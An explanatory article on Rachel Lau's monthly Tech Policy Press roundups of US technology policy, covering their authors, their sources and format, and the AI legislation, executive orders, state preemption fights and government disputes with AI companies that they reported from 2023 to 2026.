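# Rachel Lau's Tech Policy Press roundups of US AI legislation

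## What are the roundups, and who writes them?

The US Tech Policy Roundup is a monthly article about what Congress, the White House, federal agencies, the courts and the technology industry have done on technology policy. Artificial intelligence is one of its subjects, along with privacy, children's safety online, antitrust cases and government surveillance. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit online outlet, publishes it around the turn of the month. Staff at Freedman Consulting, a Washington firm, wrote the early editions by themselves and now share the work with the outlet's editors. Rachel Lau, a project manager at the firm, has co-written editions since at least August 2022 and is now listed first in the byline.

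### Lau, her firm and the outlet

Lau mainly does client work, supporting project teams with planning, research and communications, according to Freedman Consulting's staff page, *Our Team*. She interned at the firm in the spring and summer of 2021 and later joined full-time. She studied politics at Pomona College, and her earlier jobs were mostly political. They included interning for Adam Smith, the congressman for her home district in Washington State, and coordinating volunteers remotely during the 2020 Senate elections and the Georgia run-offs. Her contributor page, Tech Policy Press' *Rachel Lau*, lists her fields as technology, science and healthcare policy. Neither biography mentions technical work on AI.

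Freedman Consulting sells strategic advice to foundations, nonprofit organisations and public interest coalitions. Its *About Us* page lists technology policy as one of six specialities, alongside criminal justice reform, economic mobility, democracy, city government and partnerships between sectors. Besides research and planning, the firm does advocacy work, advising and coordinating campaigns. Its founders, Tom and Karin Freedman, both served in the Clinton White House. Alexander Hart, the senior vice president whose portfolio includes technology policy, has worked with the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The Leadership Conference is a coalition that campaigns on AI rules, which matters for judging the roundups' coverage. The firm was studying online platforms well before the roundups began. Democracy Fund's *ORS Platform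 Accountability Field Scan* (2021), a foundation's review of efforts to hold platforms responsible for harm, cites an overview of the field that Freedman Consulting released in August 2018.

Tech Policy Press is concerned with "the intersection of technology and democracy", according to the biography of its editor, Justin Hendrix, in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The outlet relied heavily on outside writers in its early days. In *Top 50 Contributor Posts of 2021*, Hendrix (2021) counted 330 posts from 120 guest contributors that year. The first roundups also came from outside writers, who worked at a consulting firm.

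### Authors since 2022

The earliest edition found is Claire Carey and Hart's *March 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2022), published on 1 April 2022. It may not have been the first, since they did not present it as the start of a series. They told readers that the firm's policy tracker "now includes" AI and asked for feedback on "this roundup", which they could have written to either existing or new readers.

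Kennedy Patlan replaced Hart a month later, starting with Carey and Patlan's *April 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2022), and was the most regular author over the next year and a half. That summer she wrote with Alex Kennedy, a colleague, and Kavya Shah, an intern, including on Patlan, Shah and Kennedy's *July 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2022). Lau's first known byline is on Patlan, Lau and Kankirawatana's *August 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2022), published on 31 August, when she was an associate about a year out of her internship.

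Patlan and Lau wrote the roundups with a changing third author. Carly Cramer had joined them by the time of Patlan, Lau and Cramer's *December 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) and was still a co-author in March 2023. J.J. Tolentino had replaced her by the time of Patlan, Lau and Tolentino's *July 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023). Patlan's last known byline is on Lau and Patlan's *December 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024), which lists Lau first. Lau and Tolentino then continued as a pair.

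Tech Policy Press became more involved in the series in mid-2024. In Lau and Tolentino's *May 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024), the firm announced that it would produce the series "in closer collaboration with Tech Policy Press", with tracking of legislation and litigation. Two months later, the outlet's staff writer Gabby Miller and managing editor Ben Lennett shared the byline of Lau, Tolentino and colleagues' *July 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024). Tolentino's last known edition is Lau, Tolentino and colleagues' *December 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025). By August 2026, Lau's co-authors were Shirley Frame, another Freedman consultant, Hendrix, and his assistant editor Ashley Faler. The same four signed the latest edition, Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), on 1 December 2026.

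The address for readers' comments has also changed, from Hart's at the firm in May 2024 to the outlet's general address for contributors in August 2026.

No edition marks who wrote which part, so readers cannot attribute any sentence to Lau in particular. *2023 US Tech Policy Year in Review* (Hart, Lau and Patlan, 2023), the only other article found under her name, is also co-written and covers five issues that shaped the year. No article by Lau alone was found, nor any statement of her own view on AI risk.

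### The database behind the early editions

Freedman Consulting was collecting bills before it published roundups. Civic Tech Field Guide's *470 tech policy resources* (2022), a directory entry, describes the firm's spreadsheet, the Tech Tracking Database. One tab held short descriptions of national bills, proposals from public interest groups and major lawsuits, with the status of each. Another held opinion polls. The firm stopped updating the spreadsheet after 23 December 2020.

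By March 2022 a tracker was running again. Carey and Hart reported that it had expanded from platform regulation to include AI, with a new tab for opportunities to take part in AI policymaking. A month later Carey and Patlan wrote that their analysis was "based on" this database, which the firm now published on a website called Tech Policy Tracker, and described it as a comprehensive collection of legislation and other proposals on platforms, AI and related subjects. The same sentence appears in the July 2022 edition and in Patlan, Lau and Cramer's *January 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023). The early roundup was in effect a readable summary of the tracker, including the new bills and polls at the end.

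By May 2024 the roundup no longer mentioned the tracker. Lau and Tolentino asked for feedback only on the roundup, while earlier authors had also asked about "the underlying tracker". There is no known notice of the tracker's closure, but a larger project probably absorbed it. In the summer of 2023, the Integrity Institute began pooling policy data with Tech Policy Press, the community group Cambridge Local First and the monitoring service Digital Policy Alert, according to the institute's *Technology Policy Tracker*. The pooled tracker took over the Freedman site's name and seems to have incorporated the firm's list of federal bills, although the partners do not list the firm as one of them.

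In a later post of the same title, the Integrity Institute says the partners released a first version in early 2024 by merging other organisations' specialised trackers. A small group of volunteers could not keep pace with new bills, so the project switched to an automatic feed from LegiScan, a database of state and federal legislation. Tech Policy Press now also runs its own *Policy Tracker*, which covers laws, regulations, government investigations and court cases. The August 2026 roundup does not name a database as its basis, so readers can no longer tell how its authors choose the bills.

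### How a bill becomes law

The roundups assume knowledge of how Congress makes laws. A member of the House or the Senate introduces a bill, which goes to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee, often after one of its subcommittees, can amend the text in a session called a markup and vote to report the bill, which means approving it and sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far. If the chamber passes the bill, the other chamber must pass the same text. If the two pass different versions, members of both can negotiate a common one in a conference. The president then signs or vetoes the bill. This must all happen within one two-year Congress, and a bill that runs out of time must be reintroduced and go through every step again.

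The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make platforms protect minors, has repeatedly advanced in Congress without becoming law. Its sponsors introduced it in February 2022, and Patlan and colleagues recorded that July that the Senate Commerce Committee had reported it, but that Congress ended without passing it. Under a new number, the bill cleared a House subcommittee in May 2024, and the Senate passed a version of it that July, but again it did not become law. A Senate committee approved another version on 5 August 2026. Any bill still unpassed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will also lapse.

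An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and Congress does not vote on it. Joe Biden's order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, gave agencies some tasks to finish within 90 days. The White House reported all of them done, according to Lau and Tolentino's *January 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024). An order is faster than legislation, but it can only direct agencies to use powers that existing law gives them, and a later president can cancel it by signing another order. Donald Trump promised to cancel Biden's order at a rally in December 2023.

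### How an edition is laid out

The January 2023 and August 2026 editions share a purpose and a few headings. Most of the rest is different.

| Part | January 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Four paragraphs, on federal action, the states, companies and the new Congress | Four paragraphs, nearly all on Meta's settlement with state attorneys general |
| Main topics | Three: congressional oversight of technology companies, a federal guide to managing AI risk, Supreme Court cases on platforms' liability | Two: government review of AI models before release, federal agencies' access to personal data |
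| Headings within a topic | Summary, Stakeholder Response, What We're Reading | Summary, What we're reading |
| Short items | None | Twenty, under White House, agencies, Congress, industry and courts |
| Bills | Seven, mostly in the authors' own words | Fifteen: four that advanced, six new in the Senate, five new in the House |
| Opinion polls | Three surveys | None |

The authors dropped the polling section first, sometime in the first five months of 2024. The Public Opinion Spotlight of January 2023 included a survey in which 1 percent of midterm voters called regulating technology companies their most important issue. By the end of that year, the section was larger than ever, and Lau and Patlan split it into AI and other technology topics.

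The Stakeholder Response section collected what lawmakers, companies, trade associations and advocacy groups had said about the month's news. The December 2023 edition didn't include it and sorted most of its news by institution instead. The section was back in January 2024 and still there in May, but it had disappeared by August 2026. Reactions now appear within the summaries, so readers have to read a whole summary to find out who supports or opposes a measure. For example, Lau and colleagues ended their account of agencies' data gathering with a paragraph of objections from civil liberties groups and a sentence on the administration's defence.

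The short items were added when the closer collaboration began in May 2024, under the title "Tech TidBits & Bytes". They were first grouped under the executive branch, Congress, civil society and industry. In August 2026 the courts had their own group, with ten of the twenty items. There were no civil society items, although the feature's standard description still listed civil society news. Items can also repeat material from the main topics. For example, a lawsuit by Democratic attorneys general over welfare recipients' data appears in both that month's second topic and the court news.

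The bill lists have become longer and less informative. In January 2023, Patlan and colleagues explained that a bill against TikTok would ban the app nationwide, forbid US companies to do business with its owner and require a report on the security threat. In August 2026, the entry for each new bill gives its number, its sponsors and a quoted phrase of official purpose, which in several cases is plainly the bill's formal long title. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, for instance, would "provide for the delivery of artificial intelligence functional bills of materials", and the entry does not explain what those are. The entries for the four bills that advanced give even less detail. Each bill was "ordered to be reported with an amendment in the nature of a ...", which means that a committee replaced the whole text and then approved it, but the entries do not name the committee or describe the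 new text.

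## Which AI developments did the roundups follow in 2023 and 2024?

The roundups treated AI as one subject among several at the start of 2023 and as the main one by the summer. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and over the next year the White House, Congress and many agencies announced plans for AI. Few of the plans in Congress became law. In 2024 the roundups reported more on stalled federal bills and, by August, on the states.

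### January to April 2023

On 26 January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the federal government, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Congress had ordered the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST spent 18 months developing it with companies and public bodies. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and decide who is responsible), map (work out where a system will operate and what could go wrong), measure (test for those risks and track them) and manage (decide which risks to act on, and act).

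Patlan and colleagues described governing as the core of NIST's framework and reported general support for it from business and civil society. The main critic they cited was Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. She called the framework a good start but said that "we're going to have to get a lot more specific" before people could know the rules. The framework is still voluntary, and NIST added a companion document in July 2024.

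AI was the second topic in the next two editions. Patlan, Lau and Cramer's *February 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) began with Biden's State of the Union address, then covered his executive order on racial equity, which directed agencies to remove bias from the technology they design and use. Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, supported the order but warned that such orders "are only as strong as their implementation". Right-wing activists called the order a mandate for "woke AI", and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

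Patlan, Lau and Cramer's *March 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) led with TikTok, whose chief executive had just testified in the House. Its AI news included warnings from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, about scammers who clone voices. It also covered a report in which the US Chamber of Commerce called for risk-based regulation and emphasized AI's benefits much more than the witnesses at that month's Senate hearing had.

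AI moved to the top of the roundup in April 2023. In late March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though no leading developer did so. Patlan, Lau and Cramer's *April 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) covered the call in half a sentence, naming Elon Musk and Bill Gates as supporters, although Gates had not signed. It quoted no one for or against a pause.

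The roundups gave far more space to a request for comment from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's adviser on communications policy. The NTIA asked how outsiders could check that an AI system works as its developer claims and does no harm. Its questions covered safety testing, access to data, ways to encourage credible assurance, and whether sectors such as healthcare and employment need their own approach. Microsoft welcomed the request, and the roundups quoted OpenAI's view that powerful systems should undergo "rigorous safety evaluations". The Leadership Conference stressed algorithmic bias in its reply. The NTIA published its conclusions in March 2024 and called for independent audits of high-risk systems.

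The same edition covered a first AI plan from Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader. Among other things, he wanted developers to disclose their data sources. At least four Republican senators showed interest in the plan.

### May to September 2023

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 and urged lawmakers to create an agency for emerging technologies, which Congress has not done. Patlan, Lau and Cramer's *May 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) opened with the hearing, and mentioned in one sentence that Altman had also signed a statement on the "risk of extinction" from AI. Its main AI topic was what agencies were doing under existing law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for instance, had explained how the 1964 Civil Rights Act applies to software that screens job applicants.

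Schumer announced his SAFE Innovation Framework on 21 June 2023. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability, and innovation was the overall aim. The framework listed goals for future laws but did not include a bill. Patlan, Kennedy and Lau's *June 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) reported that Schumer also wanted "a new process" for writing those laws, starting with a series of AI Insight Forums where senators would meet outside experts.

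That edition gave civil rights at least as much space. More than 60 organisations had asked the White House to make its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding on federal agencies. The Blueprint was a non-binding statement of principles from October 2022. A national advisory committee on AI had proposed 24 actions, and four of its members added a statement that the government should put civil and human rights ahead of corporate concerns. One of them, Janet Haven, wrote that "AI harms are not hypothetical". The response section for this topic quoted no company. Schumer's framework led to nine forums and a Senate roadmap the following May, but not to a general AI law.

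In July seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to let security experts test their products before release, share safety information with outsiders and help people recognise AI-generated content. Patlan and colleagues also covered a meeting at which Vice President Kamala Harris heard from labour, consumer and civil rights leaders, and most of the reactions they quoted were to that meeting. Senators had also received their first classified briefing on AI. Chris Coons, a Democrat, left with a greater sense of urgency, while the Republican Marco Rubio said regulation would be difficult. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, made commitments in September.

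Congress was in recess in August, so Patlan, Lau and Tolentino's *August 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) concentrated on the executive branch. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, said the coming executive order on AI was following "a completely different process" from the usual one. Civil society groups again asked Biden to base it on the AI Bill of Rights. The other main topic was a petition for the Federal Election Commission to regulate deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images or recordings) in political advertising. The commission had deadlocked in June over whether it had the authority to do so, but in August it voted unanimously to invite public comment on the petition. A year later its Republican chair announced that it would propose no new rules in 2024.

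According to a notice in the August edition, Freedman Consulting stopped actively maintaining its policy tracker on 1 September 2023, but left the contents online until at least the end of the year and allowed others to build on them.

Schumer held his first forum on 13 September, behind closed doors, with more than 65 senators. Guests included Altman, Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai, along with Wiley and the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions. According to Patlan, Lau and Tolentino's *September 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023), most who spoke afterwards wanted the government to do more but did not agree on what. Democratic senator Maria Cantwell thought Congress could pass AI legislation within a year. Mike Rounds, a Republican who later helped write the Senate's roadmap, said Congress was not yet ready to regulate.

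Senators from both parties criticized the closed format of the forums. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called it "a terrible precedent" for technology executives to meet senators in private and "answer no tough questions". Josh Hawley, a Republican, also wanted the forums open to the public. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had published a stricter plan, under which AI companies would be licensed by an independent body and liable for harm. Microsoft's president and Nvidia's chief scientist praised the plan at a hearing. Ted Cruz, a Republican, told Bloomberg that he would not support heavy-handed federal regulation. Congress has not passed an AI licensing law.

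### Biden's executive order and the rules for agencies

Three days after Biden signed his order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, Patlan and Lau's *October 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) described how the order built on the companies' commitments and assigned tasks to dozens of agencies. NIST was to develop standards to help ensure that AI tools are safe before public release, and the Commerce Department was to explain how to label and watermark AI-generated content. Other parts of the order covered privacy, consumers and workers.

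The roundup's summary left out the order's most direct demand on developers, which was that those building powerful systems give the government the results of their safety tests. *PRG News Roundup, November 1, 2023* (2023), from the Privacy Research Group at New York University's law school, included this requirement in a single paragraph on the order.

Most reactions to the order were favourable. Wiley called it "a real step forward" and asked Congress to legislate. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wanted more action on harmful police uses of AI. Two Democrats in Congress, Mark Warner and Zoe Lofgren, supported the order and also asked for legislation, while Cruz said it "marks a retreat in U.S. leadership". Patlan and Lau linked to statements from eleven more civil society organisations, but for industry's views they referred readers to a collection compiled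 by the White House. A month later they reported objections from three trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, about competition, innovation and the short time allowed for public feedback.

The order lasted less than 15 months. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal it, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues noted in *August 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024). Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

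Patlan and Lau's *November 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) reported that AI "dominated the headlines". The main development was draft guidance on how federal agencies should use AI, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Patlan and Lau listed its three aims as stronger governance, responsible innovation and risk management. Wiley Connect's *Heading into 2024, Federal AI Activity Ramps Up After AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis, explains more clearly how the draft would have worked. An agency would first decide whether a system could affect people's rights or safety. If it could, the agency would have to follow minimum practices for managing the risk.

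OMB received close to 200 comments by early December. Lau and Patlan named nine of the commenters, all civil society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brennan Center for Justice and the Leadership Conference. Many wanted better minimum practices and more public reporting, and worried that national security exceptions and other loopholes would let agencies avoid the rules. OMB issued the final guidance in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025.

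The Leadership Conference appears in the AI coverage of at least eight of the twelve editions for 2023, more than any AI company does in the response sections. This is partly because civil rights groups were very active on AI that year. The choice of organizations also fits the firm's clientele.

### The 2023 year in review

The review of the year that Hart and colleagues published on 21 December has five numbered sections:

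1. AI
2. Children's safety online
3. Reform of Section 702, the law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant
4. TikTok
5. Competition cases against large technology companies

The authors called AI the "number one hot topic" of the year but did not say whether the other four topics were listed in order of importance. They traced the attention to ChatGPT and noted that few AI-focused bills had passed.

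Seven of the ten AI highlights are actions by the White House or federal agencies, from NIST's framework in January to OMB's draft in November. The other three are Schumer's campaign, the companies' pledge and one act of Congress. The list omits the pause letter and Altman's testimony. It also puts the companies' pledge in June, although the White House announced it on 21 July. Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Horizon Scanner* (2023) confirms the July date.

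### Congress in 2024

Lau and Tolentino opened 2024 with a Senate hearing on children's safety rather than AI. At the hearing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta apologised to families. AI led again in May, when Schumer, Rounds and two other senators published a 31-page roadmap based on the nine forums. Its central recommendation was at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. It also recommended a national privacy law, standards for safety and fairness, help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and action on deepfakes.

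Lau and Tolentino found that industry was pleased with the roadmap but civil society mostly was not. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, said it would "strengthen America's global competitiveness". Alondra Nelson, who had led Biden's science office, found it "too flimsy to protect our values". Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that the money would go to the companies that already dominate AI. Thirteen organisations published a rival report. The roadmap was only advice to Senate committees, and Congress did not pass a broad AI law before its term ended.

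The Senate Rules Committee also approved three bills on AI in elections that May. One would have banned materially deceptive AI-generated images or audio of federal candidates, another would have required a notice on political advertisements made largely with AI, and the third would have provided voluntary guidelines for election officials. Civil society groups generally supported the bills, and in June more than 50 organisations asked the full Senate to vote on them. In July supporters tried and failed to pass the first two by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. None of the three reached the president before the November election.

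In their *June 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024), Lau, Tolentino and Lennett attributed that month's limited progress to the approaching election. Lau and colleagues reported more activity in July. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and its Commerce Committee approved nine bills, most of them on AI research, education and standards. Congress then left for its August recess.

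### California in August 2024

With Congress away, the roundup covered California, where the legislature had passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to test them for safety before deployment and have a way to shut them down. The state's attorney general could have sued if a model caused deaths or mass property damage. Under pressure from companies including Anthropic, Amazon and Alphabet, the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, had removed a provision that would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices even if no catastrophe had happened yet.

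Lau and colleagues described the disagreement over California's SB 1047 in more detail than they had for most federal bills. Opponents included Nancy Pelosi, eight members of Congress from California and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued that the bill would harm universities and small companies. Lofgren, who had welcomed Biden's order, thought it would burden developers without guarding against demonstrable risks. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, supported the bill, as did Musk. Anthropic concluded after the amendments that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 but signed four narrower ones covered in the same edition, including one that requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

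### What became of the federal bills

The roundups named dozens of AI bills. The table lists fifteen of the main ones and the furthest stage reported for each.

| Bill | First named in | Purpose | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAG Act | June 2023 | Tell people when they are dealing with an agency's automated system | Senate committee approval |
| National AI Commission Act | June 2023 | Set up a 20-member commission on AI regulation | Introduction |
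| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | June 2023 | Make it easier to sue over harm from generative AI | Introduction |
| AI Accountability Act | July 2023 | Study accountability for AI in communications networks | House committee approval |
| CREATE AI Act | July 2023 | Give researchers shared computing power and data | Senate committee approval |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | September 2023 | Ban deceptive AI-generated media of candidates | Failed Senate vote |
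| NO FAKES Act | October 2023 | Protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies | Draft |
| AI Labeling Act | October 2023 | Require labels on AI-generated content | Introduction |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | November 2023 | Require risk assessments for the most critical uses of AI | Senate committee approval |
| Federal AI Risk Management Act | November 2023 | Make agencies use NIST's framework | Introduction |
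| AI Transparency in Elections Act | May 2024 | Require notices on AI-generated political advertisements | Failed Senate vote |
| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | May 2024 | Write voluntary guidelines for election officials | Senate committee approval |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | June 2024 | Make platforms remove intimate images published without consent | Senate committee approval |
| DEFIANCE Act | July 2024 | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Senate passage |
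| Future of AI Innovation Act | July 2024 | Develop AI standards and evaluation tools | Senate committee approval |

None of the fifteen appears to have become law as a separate act before that Congress ended in January 2025. At least one became law later, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz reintroduced and Trump signed in May 2025. Some smaller AI measures became law as part of the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year to set military policy. The December 2023 act, for example, created a prize competition for technology that detects and watermarks AI-generated content.

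## Which AI developments have they followed since 2025?

Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, most of the roundups' AI coverage has been about three disputes: whether states may regulate AI, how much control the government has over AI companies, and whether safety rules for frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) should be binding. The roundups have also covered copyright cases, chatbots that harm children, and exports of AI chips to China.

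### State AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to H.R. 1, the budget bill known as the "Big Beautiful Bill". The moratorium would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214.

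The moratorium's reach depended on what counted as an automated decision system. According to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *May 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025), the definition included any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis whose output materially influences or replaces a human decision. Some experts thought this could cover "any meaningful use of a computer". The bill exempted state laws with criminal penalties. Another clause seemed to exempt laws that do not single out AI, but its conditions would have been hard for most civil laws to meet.

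Supporters of the moratorium, including trade groups and the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that conflicting state laws would hold back American AI. Opponents included Democrats, state attorneys general and the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought it would leave people exposed to algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. Lau and colleagues added that Congress had failed for years to pass meaningful AI legislation.

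The Senate was handling the budget bill under special rules that exclude provisions with little connection to the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, so that states taking the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. He later appeared to limit this condition to states that accepted part of a new $500 million fund. Democrats argued that the wording still let the Commerce Department withhold the rest of the broadband money.

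Seventeen Republican governors and 260 state legislators also objected to the moratorium. In the last days of June, its supporters cut it to five years and exempted some kinds of law, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *June 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025), published the same day, reported that the amendment to remove it came from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat.

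*September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) covered a new House bill for a five-year moratorium, along with Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules. Meanwhile, states kept legislating. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, requires AI companies with annual revenues above $500 million to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. *October 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that industry was divided over the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it imperfect but sound in its core ideas, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it could squeeze out startups.

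Andreessen Horowitz was also funding a political campaign against state rules as one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million by November 2025. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, which would make AI companies publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025) led with this spending and described two super PACs started by Meta. Two former congressmen, one from each party, planned to raise $50 million for candidates who favoured safeguards.

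AI companies were on both sides. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger regulation and ran advertisements against a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. Lau and Frame's *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) put Leading the Future's network at $125 million by then and Meta's campaign in state elections at $65 million. Bores lost his congressional primary in June, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

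In November 2025, Trump asked Congress to include a moratorium on state AI laws in the annual defence act. Congress passed the act without one, and in December he signed an executive order against those laws. The order directed the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and two regulatory commissions to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws. Commerce was to restrict some broadband funding for states with such laws, and other agencies were to consider withholding grants.

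*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), by Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, reports mostly hostile reactions to Trump's executive order on state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that "an executive order can't block states". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology likewise argued that only Congress can preempt state laws. The administration defended the order as necessary for competing with China, and Trump's adviser David Sacks promised to leave child safety laws alone.

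The order had few visible results at first. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had set up a task force to challenge state laws. But states were still awaiting clarity on preemption when a deadline under the order passed on 11 March, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The department joined its first case against a state AI law in April, supporting xAI's challenge to a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement because Colorado might amend the law, so Lau, Frame and Lennett's *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) could not report a ruling on its validity.

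In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a national AI law. It would override state rules on algorithmic discrimination, transparency and high-risk systems, but leave states their general consumer and child protection laws. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *March 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) covered it alongside a draft bill from Blackburn that combined preemption with child safety rules and audits of high-risk systems. Blackburn had argued in 2025 that Congress should not block the states before passing a child safety law. Five House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the December order.

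By June the proposals had become narrower. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Civil society and labour groups opposed it because it would still override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### The government and AI companies

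The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over how the armed forces could use Claude, the company's AI model. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful military purpose. Anthropic prohibited its use for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei refused to drop these limits. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk to national security". The government had never publicly applied that label to an American company, and it threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors. Agencies had six months to phase Claude out, since it had been the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

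OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and in early March the company added terms against mass surveillance of Americans. Lau and Frame also quoted Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who pointed out that existing law allows much AI-enabled surveillance regardless of a contract's terms.

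Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington, D.C. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked both Trump's ban and the Pentagon's label, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for the company's speech. But the Pentagon had issued the label under two laws, and the Washington case concerned one of them. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label. Anthropic could therefore work with other agencies but not under defence contracts. In May, the Pentagon agreed with eight other companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks.

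At the same time, the administration worried about what new models could do. Anthropic had briefed officials in April on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. The White House then drafted an executive order under which companies could give the government access to new models up to 90 days before release. Trump postponed the order on 21 May because he did not want to hinder AI development. Lau and Frame's *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cited a Politico report that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had opposed the order.

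The order Trump signed on 2 June was weaker. It asked developers to submit frontier models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and told agencies to develop classified tests to decide which models to cover. Lau and colleagues wrote that it "exceeded any prior federal intervention in the AI industry". That is doubtful, because Biden's order required developers of powerful systems to report their safety tests.

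The administration went much further about two weeks later. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, but Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls that restricted foreigners' access to both models, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not block only foreigners in real time, so it took the models offline for everyone.

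Lawmakers from both parties asked the Commerce Department for the legal basis of the controls. Trahan complained that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, who had written much of Trump's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, described the government's requirements as secret and constantly changing. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic blocked the jailbreak, but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to customers vetted by the White House. It released them more widely about two weeks later, when an official said that "no such permission is required or granted".

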